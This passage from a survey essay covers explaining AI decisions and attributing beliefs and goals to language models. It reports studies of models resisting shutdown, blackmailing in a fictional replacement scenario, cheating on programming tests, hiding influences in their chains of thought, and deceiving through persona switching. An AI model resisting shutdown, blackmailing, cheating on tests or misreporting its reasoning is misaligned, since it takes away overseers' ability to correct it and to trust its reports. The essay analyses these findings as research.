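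A later commitment also doesn't help an applicant whom the officer has already refused for a different reason. And the bank can make the commitment on its network's behalf by announcing that address doesn't count, testing whether this is true, and retraining or replacing the network if it isn't. Peters deliberately compares one person with one system, so he doesn't consider this arrangement. His argument gives banks a good reason to adopt it, but a weaker reason to prefer officers to networks.

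Peters adds that an opaque human judgment may have a sound origin. An experienced doctor may recognise an illness at once because of explicit rules she learned years ago, even if she has since forgotten them. He concedes that people absorb prejudices in the same way.

### Unfamiliar kinds of opacity

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that machines may be no less transparent than people but argues that they could still be more worrying. He is concerned with what the opaque part of a decision-maker might do. Human minds evolved slowly, in similar environments, and resemble one another, and we have long experience of how they go wrong. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals.

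Hill's most extreme example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned that an AI system might carry out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips. Hill says that human judgment, however opaque, won't lead anyone to that decision. His other example is discrimination. Zerilli and colleagues had answered worries about biased algorithms by noting that people are biased too. Hill replies that people are biased in predictable ways, while a network may produce new forms of discrimination and new ways of hiding them.

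This is a strong point when applied to loans. A regulator who suspects a credit officer of prejudice knows to check how she treats people from poor neighbourhoods. But a network might penalise some combination of shopping habits and phone settings that happens to identify the same people, and nobody would think to check for it.

However, Hill slightly overstates the conclusion of Zerilli and colleagues, which he takes to be that it is a mistake to want opaque AI to be more transparent. They say they want more transparency, and question only whether it should take the form of an account of the system's inner workings. Hill's objection still applies to this weaker claim, because reasons given after the fact could conceal a dangerous process.

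Greater transparency may not be the only remedy. If people worry about a system because it is unfamiliar, evidence that it behaves safely in many varied tests should reduce that worry. Testing is less reassuring when a system might behave differently in conditions that the tests left out. The need to look inside a system is therefore greater when it can do more harm and when its future circumstances are harder to foresee. That need is much smaller for a network that only scores loan applications than for one that can act freely on the internet.

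### Whether anyone considered the applicant

Another objection is that a bank wrongs an applicant if it relies on a score that nobody there understands, even if the score is accurate. On this view, a person is entitled to have someone consider his circumstances. An officer who sees only the number 0.794 doesn't know whether the network took account of the illness that made the applicant miss three payments, so she can't say that anyone considered it.

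The objection identifies a real wrong, but opacity isn't quite the cause. If the bank replaced the network with the rule "refuse everyone whose debts exceed half their income", the rule would be completely transparent but would leave out the applicant's illness. An officer who refused him after a glance at his clothes wouldn't have considered the illness either. A network that nobody can read might have used that information, if it was in his file.

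The applicant needs a chance to present the fact to someone who can change the decision. An explanation helps because he can't explain the missed payments until he knows they counted against him. An accurate statement of reasons would be enough for him to learn that.

### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people rights over certain decisions that computers make without human involvement, including the right to ask for a human review and the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Zerilli and colleagues worried that the law could extend to a system's inner workings, because draft official guidance recommended giving a complex mathematical explanation when experts needed one to check a decision.

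The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's finances inadequate. The court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had applied to the customer's data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. It might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. An agency that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

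For the applicant with heavy debts, a suitable explanation might be that the network would have approved him if his payments had taken less than 40 per cent of his income. This is close to what Zerilli and colleagues wanted, because it is short and he can act on it. It doesn't need to mention beliefs or goals. But it must describe what the system really did, so a plausible reason that played no part in the result would not satisfy the court.

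Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most uses of AI that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, when the decision seriously affects someone. Unlike the data protection rules, it clearly applies when an officer makes the final decision with the help of a score. The bank would have to explain what part the score played and what else counted, but would not have to describe the network's design.

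Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, applicants probably can't count on it before then. The postponed duties include keeping technical documentation for the authorities. The Act therefore lets applicants learn what mattered in the decision and lets the authorities examine the design, much as the plane crash example suggests.

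### Reasons in fluent language

Most of this debate took place before language models were widely used, when a bank that wanted an explanation by reasons had to build one. A language model can now produce a fluent explanation of any decision at almost no cost, which seems to make the fourth step of the double-standard argument much easier to satisfy.

It makes the argument weaker in one respect. A clear, sensible reason is some evidence that a credit officer thought carefully, though less than people suppose. It is much weaker evidence of careful thought in a system that can write equally good reasons for approving and refusing the same loan. People may not allow for this. The players' remarks in the Frogger study were popular even though they had no direct link to the network's moves. Bonezzi and colleagues found that people project more onto whatever seems similar to them. If so, a system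 that talks like a person may also make people feel that they understand it better than they do, but the experiments did not test this.

Peters warned in 2022 that systems which give humanlike reasons could mislead people into assuming the systems are committed to those reasons as a person would be. His argument applies less exactly to language models than to LIME, because a language model's explanation need not come from a separate program. A reason the model writes becomes part of the input from which it computes its next words, so it can influence what the model does later in the same conversation. It may also influence the decision itself if the model writes the reason first. Researchers have to test whether the stated reason matches what produced the decision, a property called *faithfulness*.

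The reason a language model gives for a decision normally stops influencing it when the conversation ends. If a bank uses a model to assess each application separately, the model will have no record of the reason it gave the previous applicant unless the bank supplies one. A bank officer who tells one applicant that his address didn't matter can remember saying so when she reads the next file. With a language model, the bank has to keep the record and check that later decisions agree with it.

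## Attributing beliefs and goals to language models from behaviour, from 2022

People who read the reason a language model gives for refusing a loan may conclude that it thought the applicant had too much debt and wanted to protect the bank. They might conclude the same just from which loans it approves and refuses, as they might infer that a woman expects rain because she is carrying an umbrella. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether such conclusions can be true of a language model and whether they help predict what it will do.

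### Bob and BOT

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, thinks it would be a mistake to say literally that a simple program built on a language model knows something. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob and BOT, a program of this kind, which country lies south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Shanahan accepts that Alice can casually say that both of them knew. People talk like this about phones and watches, and it does no harm because nobody means it literally. But language models are so fluent that people may start to mean it literally.

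He starts with the bare model, its design and weights, which computes what words are likely to come next. A model can predict that "little" will follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but it makes no sense to say that it knows *that* twinkle, twinkle, little. Similarly, he argues, predicting the word "Burundi" isn't the same as knowing where Burundi is. The model contains the information, but so does an encyclopedia, which has no beliefs. The whole program could have beliefs in principle, but BOT doesn't, because it can't check its words against the world or argue about them with people, as Bob can.

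The nursery rhyme shows that a system can predict words without a corresponding belief, but a system might still use something like a belief to make some of its predictions. The Othello network was trained only to predict moves, yet it learned to track the board and use that information. Shanahan's point about checking words against the world also applies less well to many current systems, which search the web, run programs and change their answers when the results contradict them.

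### Playing a part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggested a way to keep using words like "believes" and "wants" without applying them literally to the model. In their account, the model plays a character, and the beliefs and desires belong to the character. Similarly, a theatregoer can say that Hamlet wants revenge without thinking that the actor does.

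They add that a language model is more like someone improvising than an actor who has studied one role in advance. It begins with many characters that would fit the conversation so far and narrows them down as it goes. Suppose that a conversation about money is equally compatible with a cautious adviser and a reckless one. The cautious adviser would recommend paying off debts first 90 per cent of the time, and the reckless one 30 per cent. If the model writes that recommendation, the probability that the character is cautious rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent, and the model's next words will tend to suit a cautious person. If it had written something else, it would have gone on to play someone different. An observer who correctly attributes caution to the model in one conversation may therefore be wrong to expect it in the next.

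### Whether good interpretation is enough

An actor who plays Hamlet has beliefs and desires of his own, which he shows when he leaves the theatre. It is less clear what beliefs and desires a language model has apart from those of the characters it plays. This matters for *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes the best sense of what it does. Davidson, Dennett and Lewis held different forms of this view.

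Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend the idea that language models resemble photocopiers, which pass on meaning that people have already given to words. Even a new sentence could get its meaning from the texts the model learned from. A new name for a new thing is harder to explain this way. Suppose a model writes a program, calls it Marigold, and later warns the user that Marigold has a fault. No earlier text used the name for this program. The simplest explanation is that the model intended to refer to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that, if interpretationism is true, such cases are evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. A sceptic could answer that the user gives the name its meaning by taking it to stand for the program.

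In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models have genuine internal representations according to most leading theories, partly because of the kind of evidence that probes provide. They leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that desires require.

The case is different for *language agents*, programs that use a language model to write down observations, goals and plans, and then act on them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that these records have content and affect what the agent does. On theories that treat beliefs as inner sentences with the right effects, such an agent has beliefs, and its language of thought is English. Someone who defines belief by the details of human psychology could still deny this, because the agent's inner workings are so different from a human's.

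Interpretationists and their critics can agree on how to test whether attributing a belief or goal to a model improves predictions of its behaviour, even though no experiment will decide between their theories. For interpretationists, the result partly settles whether the model has that belief or goal.

### A character made from human text

Explaining a neural network as if it were a person might seem likely to fail, since a network's internals are so unlike a brain. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain why it could succeed anyway. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Their account runs as follows:

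1. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote. In one of their examples, Linda asks David for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, the model has to take account of what each of them knows and wants.
2. The model therefore learns to simulate a great many characters, or *personas*, including real people, fictional people and fictional machines.
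3. Developers then train it on conversations in which an "Assistant" answers a user. This training mostly selects and refines one persona.
4. What the finished system does depends largely on the Assistant's traits, including its apparent beliefs and goals.

If this is right, folk psychology works on the Assistant because the model uses something like folk psychology to produce it. Human ideas about minds would then shape the Assistant's behaviour, much as living with people shapes a dog's.

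The best evidence comes from how models change when researchers train them on something narrow. Models trained to slip security flaws into code unasked also began to express a wish to harm people. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, models learned to write the same code without becoming hostile. This is hard to explain if a model only learns to copy the code. It makes sense if training changes the model's picture of the sort of character who would write it, because hiding flaws from someone suggests malice and supplying them on request doesn't. In a stranger case, models trained to use outdated names for birds said that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

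Those results came before Marks and colleagues published their account, so the account explains them but did not predict them. Another study they cite comes closer to testing the account. Tice and colleagues (2026) added more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to a model's early training text, and the finished assistant behaved worse. Adding descriptions of well-behaved systems made the assistant behave better.

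Some mistakes don't look human. Models with advanced mathematical skills have stated, for example, that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues reply that an author who thinks water boils at 50 degrees will write characters who think so too. On their view, the Assistant's intentions are humanlike, but the model's abilities limit how well it can portray them. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to refute, since almost any odd behaviour could count as a poor portrayal. To use it fairly, researchers need separate evidence that the model lacks the relevant ability.

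### What may lie behind the character

Marks and colleagues don't know how much of a system's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. On one view, the model is like an alien creature that has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask it could drop. On the opposite view, the model is like an operating system running a simulation, and only the characters in the simulation have goals. A view between these is that training might add a simple mechanism that switches between characters. For example, a model rewarded for keeping users talking could learn to present whichever character a given user found most engaging, even if none of the characters wanted to keep anyone talking.

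Such switching could make an ordinary attribution false. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, the system deceives people although no character is lying. A bank's model could likewise answer a regulator's questions about neighbourhoods by playing a character who had never noticed them. An investigator who judged only whether that character seemed honest would miss the deception.

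In an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Assistant's preferences appeared in text that the model wrote as the user. The user promised to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the model would solve an easy probability problem, and if it landed tails, the model would write a program for poisoning a city's water. The user's message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, it favoured the outcome leading to the task it preferred, while the model before Assistant training usually gave each side about an even chance.

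A model that only predicted what users write should not have favoured heads. Marks and colleagues think the result rules out the most extreme version of the operating-system view but leaves several others possible. The model itself may have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the model's other characters.

### Utilities from forced choices

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' preferences are consistent enough to predict their choices in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They gave models many pairs of possible events, asked which of each pair they would prefer, and fitted a utility to each event, much as Ramsey proposed to do for people. Models don't always give the same answer, so the method treats the utility of an event *A* as varying around an average *μ*, with variance *σ*². The probability that the model chooses *A* over *B* is then

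*P*(*A* over *B*) = Φ[(*μ*_A − *μ*_B) / √(*σ*_A² + *σ*_B²)]

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to the number in brackets. Suppose that the averages for *A*, *B* and *C* are 1, 0 and −1 and each variance is 0.5, so that the square root is always 1. The model should choose *A* over *B* 84 per cent of the time, and *B* over *C* equally often. It should choose *A* over *C* about 98 per cent of the time. If it usually chose *C* over *A* instead, no set of utilities would fit its choices.

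The fit improved in more capable models. Their choices were more decisive, and they seldom preferred *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*. In the largest models, such cycles made up less than 1 per cent of cases. These models also valued a gamble at close to the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability. Some of the preferences were disturbing. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

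Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reached a less favourable conclusion about stated preferences in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They studied surveys meant to measure which culture's values a model shares. Changes to the question format often changed the result, though they should have made no difference. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues poorly predicted its agreement on others, and instructions to answer as a member of a particular culture had erratic effects.

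These findings are compatible. A model could rank *A* above *B* above *C* every time in one format and reverse the order every time in another. Each ranking would be consistent, but neither would predict the model's choices in the other format. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, which removes any bias towards the first option. But combining answers can make choices look more settled than they are, as Davidson found when the circles in his subjects' choices almost disappeared from the combined results.

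Forced choices can also mislead, because someone who thinks that all lives matter equally still has to pick one answer, and a slight, irrelevant tendency towards one country would then look like a moral view. Utilities fitted to answers in one format would be better evidence of a preference if they also predicted answers in another format and what the model did when it had a real task. The evidence so far supports saying that a model has preferences under particular conditions more than it supports saying that it has fixed values.

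### Expectations from one answer

Most people form an impression of a model from a few answers before they rely on it, rather than fitting utilities to it. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied these impressions in 2024. They collected about 19,000 judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task. For each judgment, someone saw whether a person or a model had answered one question correctly, then estimated how likely that person or model was to answer another correctly.

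People made these inferences consistently enough that a computer could learn to predict them, but the models' abilities didn't always match what people inferred. When mistakes were serious, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a smaller one on the questions people chose to give it, because people who had seen its impressive answers trusted it with questions it couldn't answer. The models in that study are now old, and newer ones make fewer such mistakes, but a lower error rate doesn't by itself make the remaining errors occur where people expect them.

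In *Human Learning about AI*, Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux traced part of the problem to projection, in which people expect AI systems to find the same tasks easy and hard as humans do. People lowered their opinion of a system too much when it failed at something easy for humans, and raised it too much when it succeeded at something hard for humans. The experiments suggest that making a system seem more human could increase projection and so make people's expectations less accurate.

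This doesn't contradict the persona account, which is about what the Assistant is apparently trying to do. A user may correctly believe that the Assistant is trying to help with her taxes, even if she is mistaken in thinking it can add up her receipts.

### Why models resisted shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that several models had interfered with attempts to shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the fullest version of the experiment. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time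 when given no instruction about how to respond to a shutdown.

Many people read this as self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, tested a duller explanation, that the models had received two conflicting orders and didn't know which mattered more. The user had told them to finish the problems, and a shutdown would prevent it. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times for each wording, and later tried their clearest wordings on o3 and o4-mini. The results for Gemini and for Grok 4, the most resistant of Palisade's models, were:

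| What the model was told about shutdown | Grok 4 resisted | Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't comply at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 93% | 93% |
| To allow it | 72% | 16% |
| To allow it even with the task unfinished | 67% | not tested |
| That it takes priority over everything else | 2% | 0% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | not tested | 0% |

The two columns measure different things, because Palisade counted successful resistance, while Google DeepMind counted anything except immediately running the command. Much of what Gemini did was harmless, such as trying to hand in its answers early. In Palisade's test, telling models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 2 per cent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5.

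According to CleanTechnica (2025), Palisade replied that ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation" because some resistance persisted under its clearer instructions. Models also resisted more often when they learned that they would "never run again". News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose to 97 per cent when the instruction to comply was in the system prompt, even though this prompt contains the developer's standing instructions and should carry more authority than a user's message.

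Palisade Research has itself suggested a third explanation, that training makes models "go hard" at whatever task they have. Such a model would understand that it should stop but give too much weight to finishing. The three explanations lead to different predictions:

| Change to the test | Models value survival | Instructions conflict | Models overvalue the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task | Resistance continues | No resistance | No resistance |
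| Instructions clearly put shutdown first | Some resistance remains, unless obedience matters more | Resistance stops | Resistance falls |
| The model learns that shutdown is permanent | Resistance rises | Little change | Resistance rises if the task is unfinished |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda made the change in the top row, giving the order to shut down after the models had submitted their answers. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini then complied every time. This is the strongest evidence against a general drive to survive, because nothing that should matter to such a drive had changed.

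The evidence about permanence is less clear. Gemini complied every time after learning that its developers would wipe it and install a newer model. But it had also received the clear instruction to put shutdown first, which had already reduced its resistance to zero. The test therefore shows that the instruction outweighed any wish to survive, but not that Gemini had no such wish. Palisade found an effect of permanence, but a model that will never run again can also never finish its maths problems, so overvaluing the task would also explain the result. A better test would let models finish the task and then tell them that a shutdown was permanent, without giving them that instruction.

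Another possible explanation is that Gemini took the shutdown message to be part of the challenge. Its chain of thought raised this possibility in a third of the runs where it hadn't complied, and in 89 per cent of the much smaller number of failures after it had been warned to expect the message. One reader of the study objected that the original instructions were clear enough, since a pupil who knows that someone may take his pen during a quiz, and that he should let them, doesn't hide the pen. One of the researchers answered that an escape room was a better comparison, because a player who hears that picking up a key will end the game early may assume that the real puzzle is how to get the key anyway.

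Another reader thought the dispute missed what was worrying. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being turned off, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. People also can't write an instruction against every harmful step that would help with some task. One of the researchers agreed that an agent reasoning this way would be dangerous, but thought the danger far more manageable if models take their goals from instructions, since people could then also tell them what always comes first.

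Thorstad adds that agents can have several goals, and that an agent that also cared about people's wishes might gain nothing overall by resisting. He regards Palisade's results as weak evidence about catastrophes because the task was harmless, the results came from one study of one task, most of the persistent resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions removed the resistance in Google DeepMind's tests.

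*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a later test for self-preservation, from *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), that swaps the model's role. The model has to decide whether to replace one piece of software with another. In one version it is the software already in use, and in the other it is the candidate replacement. If it invents costs of switching when it would be replaced, but dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement, a general dislike of upgrades can't be the reason. The test avoids the conflict between instructions that made Palisade's test hard to interpret, but it still doesn't distinguish a model that wants to survive from one playing a character who does.

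Researchers at the University of California have reported that models acted to protect other models from shutdown. According to Fortune (2026), they considered several motives, including an aversion to harming other agents and patterns learned from human stories of loyalty. A desire for self-preservation wouldn't directly explain this behaviour, so researchers who observed only that a model resisted a shutdown could easily have attributed the wrong motive to it.

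Conflicting instructions and an excessive drive to finish tasks explain most of what happened with the models of 2025. Nobody has shown that these models valued survival for its own sake, though a weak preference for it could have gone unnoticed.

### Changing "desperation" from inside

Rewording a prompt changes many things at once, but researchers with access to a model's activations can change one internal pattern without changing the prompt. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and recorded the activation pattern for each emotion. To check these patterns, they gave the model messages that differed only in how much of a painkiller the user claimed to have taken. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" pattern grew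 stronger and the "calm" pattern grew weaker.

They then used a well-known test in which the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of the model that Anthropic never released blackmailed someone in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised this rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. The released model rarely blackmails anyone in these tests.

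Two further results are evidence that interfering with a model's activations does not simply make it behave badly. Moderately strengthening "anger" led to more blackmail, but at high strength the model revealed the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the secret to threaten the executive. Weakening "nervous" also led to more blackmail, as if the model had lost its hesitation. From folk psychology, we would expect the same differences between someone who is angry and someone who has stopped worrying about the consequences.

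The "desperate" pattern also appeared when the model faced programming tests that it couldn't pass honestly. The pattern grew with each failure and peaked as the model considered cheating. Strengthening it produced more cheating, sometimes in text that looked calm and methodical. "Desperation" seems to meet Bennett's condition fairly well, because it unites blackmail over a replacement with cheating in a program. Someone judging only from the model's words would sometimes have missed the emotion.

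Anthropic stresses that the study doesn't show that the model feels anything. The study also doesn't show what Alex was desperate for. The pattern could make drastic action more likely whether the goal was to survive, to keep working for the company or to play out a tense story convincingly. The same pattern also grew stronger while the model was reading the executive's pleas to keep his affair secret, so it tracks whichever character's emotion matters at the time. This fits the persona account well, but it also means that researchers who see the pattern have to work out whose desperation it represents.

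### The lesson of the ape-language studies

In the 1970s, several teams tried to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Some people concluded that she had invented a name for the swan, but she might have been signing about the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, studied recordings of the sessions and concluded in 1979 that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers or responding to their prompts.

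Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), see the same mistakes in research on AI *scheming*, in which a system secretly pursues goals that conflict with its developers' goals. They think researchers in this field are too quick to attribute human traits to AI, rely too much on striking anecdotes, and often lack a clear theory or hypothesis to test. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) similarly argues that we can learn more about people than about language models from stories of AI with a will to survive.

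The warning applies well to early reactions to the shutdown results, when some people described a survival drive before anyone had checked whether models would also resist shutdown after finishing their work. The same complaint applies to the blackmail test, because its designers wrote the emails that presented Alex with both a threat and material for blackmail. Models may also pick up cues from their testers, as Nim did from his teachers. Gemini's suspicion that the shutdown was a puzzle may be an example.

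But researchers can now do much more to correct such mistakes than the ape researchers could. They can run the same scene a thousand times with one sentence changed, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did within months of Palisade's first report. They can also strengthen a pattern inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes as the supposed motive predicts, which nobody could do with Washoe. Summerfield and colleagues' criticism is a reason to demand these tests before naming a motive, but researchers can still say that a model "wants" or "believes" something when the attribution passes them.

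Another answer is that the motive hardly matters, because a model that disables its off switch is dangerous whatever its reason. This is true of the immediate danger, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that misread instructions could cause serious accidents. But the remedy depends on the motive. Clearer instructions should fix the problem if the model is confused about its orders, whereas if it valued its own survival, they would work only as long as it valued obedience more.

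## Asking language models for their reasons, from 2023

Researchers can ask a language model why it ignored a shutdown order and get a fluent answer, which they could never get from a chimpanzee. Many models also generate a chain of thought before they act, so researchers often have an explanation to read without asking for one. Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether these explanations accurately describe the models that generate them.

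### Answers that follow a cue

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Like Nisbett and Wilson, they deliberately introduced an influence and checked whether the explanations mentioned it. They asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both long obsolete, to reason through multiple-choice questions in writing. Some prompts began with solved examples in which the right answer was always option A, and in others the user mentioned which answer he thought was right.

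The models often followed these cues to a wrong answer, which lowered their accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported such answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

One question was whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence. Without the cue, a model reasoned that Rooney is a footballer and that the eighteen is part of a football pitch, so the sentence is plausible. When the cue pointed to "implausible", it wrote that the phrase was uncommon in football and probably came from American football or golf.

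The cue had changed both the model's argument and its answer. So the model may have answered "implausible" because of the argument it had just written, as a shopper may really have chosen her stockings because they seemed soft.

### Planted hints

Developers train *reasoning models* to work through a problem at length before answering, and many people hoped this would make their explanations more complete. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question twice, with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, a visual pattern across solved examples, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system containing the answer.

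A model that switches to the hinted answer has probably used the hint, but some switches happen by chance. The researchers estimated the number of chance switches by counting switches to answers that the hint didn't favour. Suppose each question has four options and, over 1,000 questions, a model switches to the hinted answer 200 times and to the other two answers 40 times in total. Chance then produces about 20 switches to each answer, so the hint probably caused 180 of the 200. If the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint in 36 cases, the acknowledgement rate is 36/180, or 20 per cent.

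When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. For the hint about unauthorised access, the rates were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were usually longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Other tests have given very different rates, even for the same model. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described the influence of a cue 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. Perhaps R1 mentioned hints mainly when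 it had a reason to reject them.

Faithfulness still varies widely among newer models. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a comparison of 12 models with public weights found faithfulness rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and a model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The same paper cites evidence that rewarding a model only for correct answers can lower faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without affecting accuracy. A single figure for the faithfulness of chains of thought would therefore mean little.

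*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any short account of a large computation leaves things out, and an incomplete explanation isn't necessarily false. This is a fair defence of a model that gives a real consideration but omits the hint that pointed to it. The defence doesn't apply to the cases that *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions, where models wrote that they saw no hint in a question while using one.

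The defence is also of little use to someone refused a loan. If a manager's note at the top of the file led the bank's model to refuse him, an explanation that mentions only his debts leaves out the reason he most needs to challenge.

### Whether the written reasoning does any work

A chain of thought could mention every influence and still have no effect on the answer. Tamera Lanham and colleagues devised four tests for this in 2023, which *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes:

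- Ask for the answer without the reasoning and see whether it is the same.
- Insert a mistake into the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.
- Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, which should make no difference.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler and see whether the answer survives.

Suppose a bank's model writes that an applicant's debt payments take 55 per cent of his income, then rejects his application. A researcher changes the figure to 15 per cent and lets the model continue. If it still rejects him, the written figure may not have affected the decision, or the model may have detected that the new figure didn't match the file. The researcher would need to read what the model wrote after the change to help tell which.

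*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a study that corrupted individual steps in a chain of thought. The study found that corrupting a step no longer affected the answer after about 70 to 85 per cent of the chain. The answer was apparently fixed by then.

Explanations can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models pairs of questions that should have opposite answers, such as whether one place is further south than another and then the reverse. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and gave a different argument each time. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Tests with planted hints therefore probably overstate how often explanations are unfaithful on ordinary questions, at least for the better models.

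### Explanations that predict behaviour

An incomplete explanation can still be useful. If the model really refused the applicant because of his debts, someone who learns this should be better at predicting what it would do with a similar applicant who owes less. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a way to measure this. People predict a model's answers to altered questions before and after reading its explanation. They must predict the model's answer rather than the right one, since a model's mistakes are part of its behaviour.

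Harry Mayne and colleagues applied the same idea to 18 recent models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), with other language models making the predictions. They measured

gain = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀)

where *a*₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and *a*₁ the share with it. If explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent, they remove 5 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 25 per cent. The models' gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were seriously misleading.

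These results are compatible with the hint experiments, because a model's explanation can describe how it usually weighs the facts of a case but leave out an unusual influence that the researchers introduced. Morris and colleagues' findings about people are compatible with the stocking experiment for much the same reason.

Another approach is to ask the model what would have changed its decision. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models make the smallest edit to a text that would change their own classification of it, then checked whether the edit worked. Larger models succeeded much more often, but the researchers concluded that reliability needs testing each time. This kind of explanation suits a loan applicant because it is close to what the EU court thought might be enough. The bank can check it by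 running the edited application.

Developers can also train models with such checks. *Position* (2026), which argues for making models more self-consistent, proposes altering the factors presented as decisive in a model's chain of thought and rewarding the model if its behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, and also improved at predicting the effects of planted hints, which the training had not covered. The paper doesn't claim that either model was observing its own internal state.

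### How a model adds 36 and 59

All these tests compare explanations with behaviour. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared one with the mechanism. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, answers "36 + 59" without writing any steps. Their diagrams estimate how features inside the model influence one another, and they test such diagrams by suppressing features and observing the effect. The main steps were:

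1. Some features respond to the rough size of the two numbers. These activate a feature for sums of about 92.
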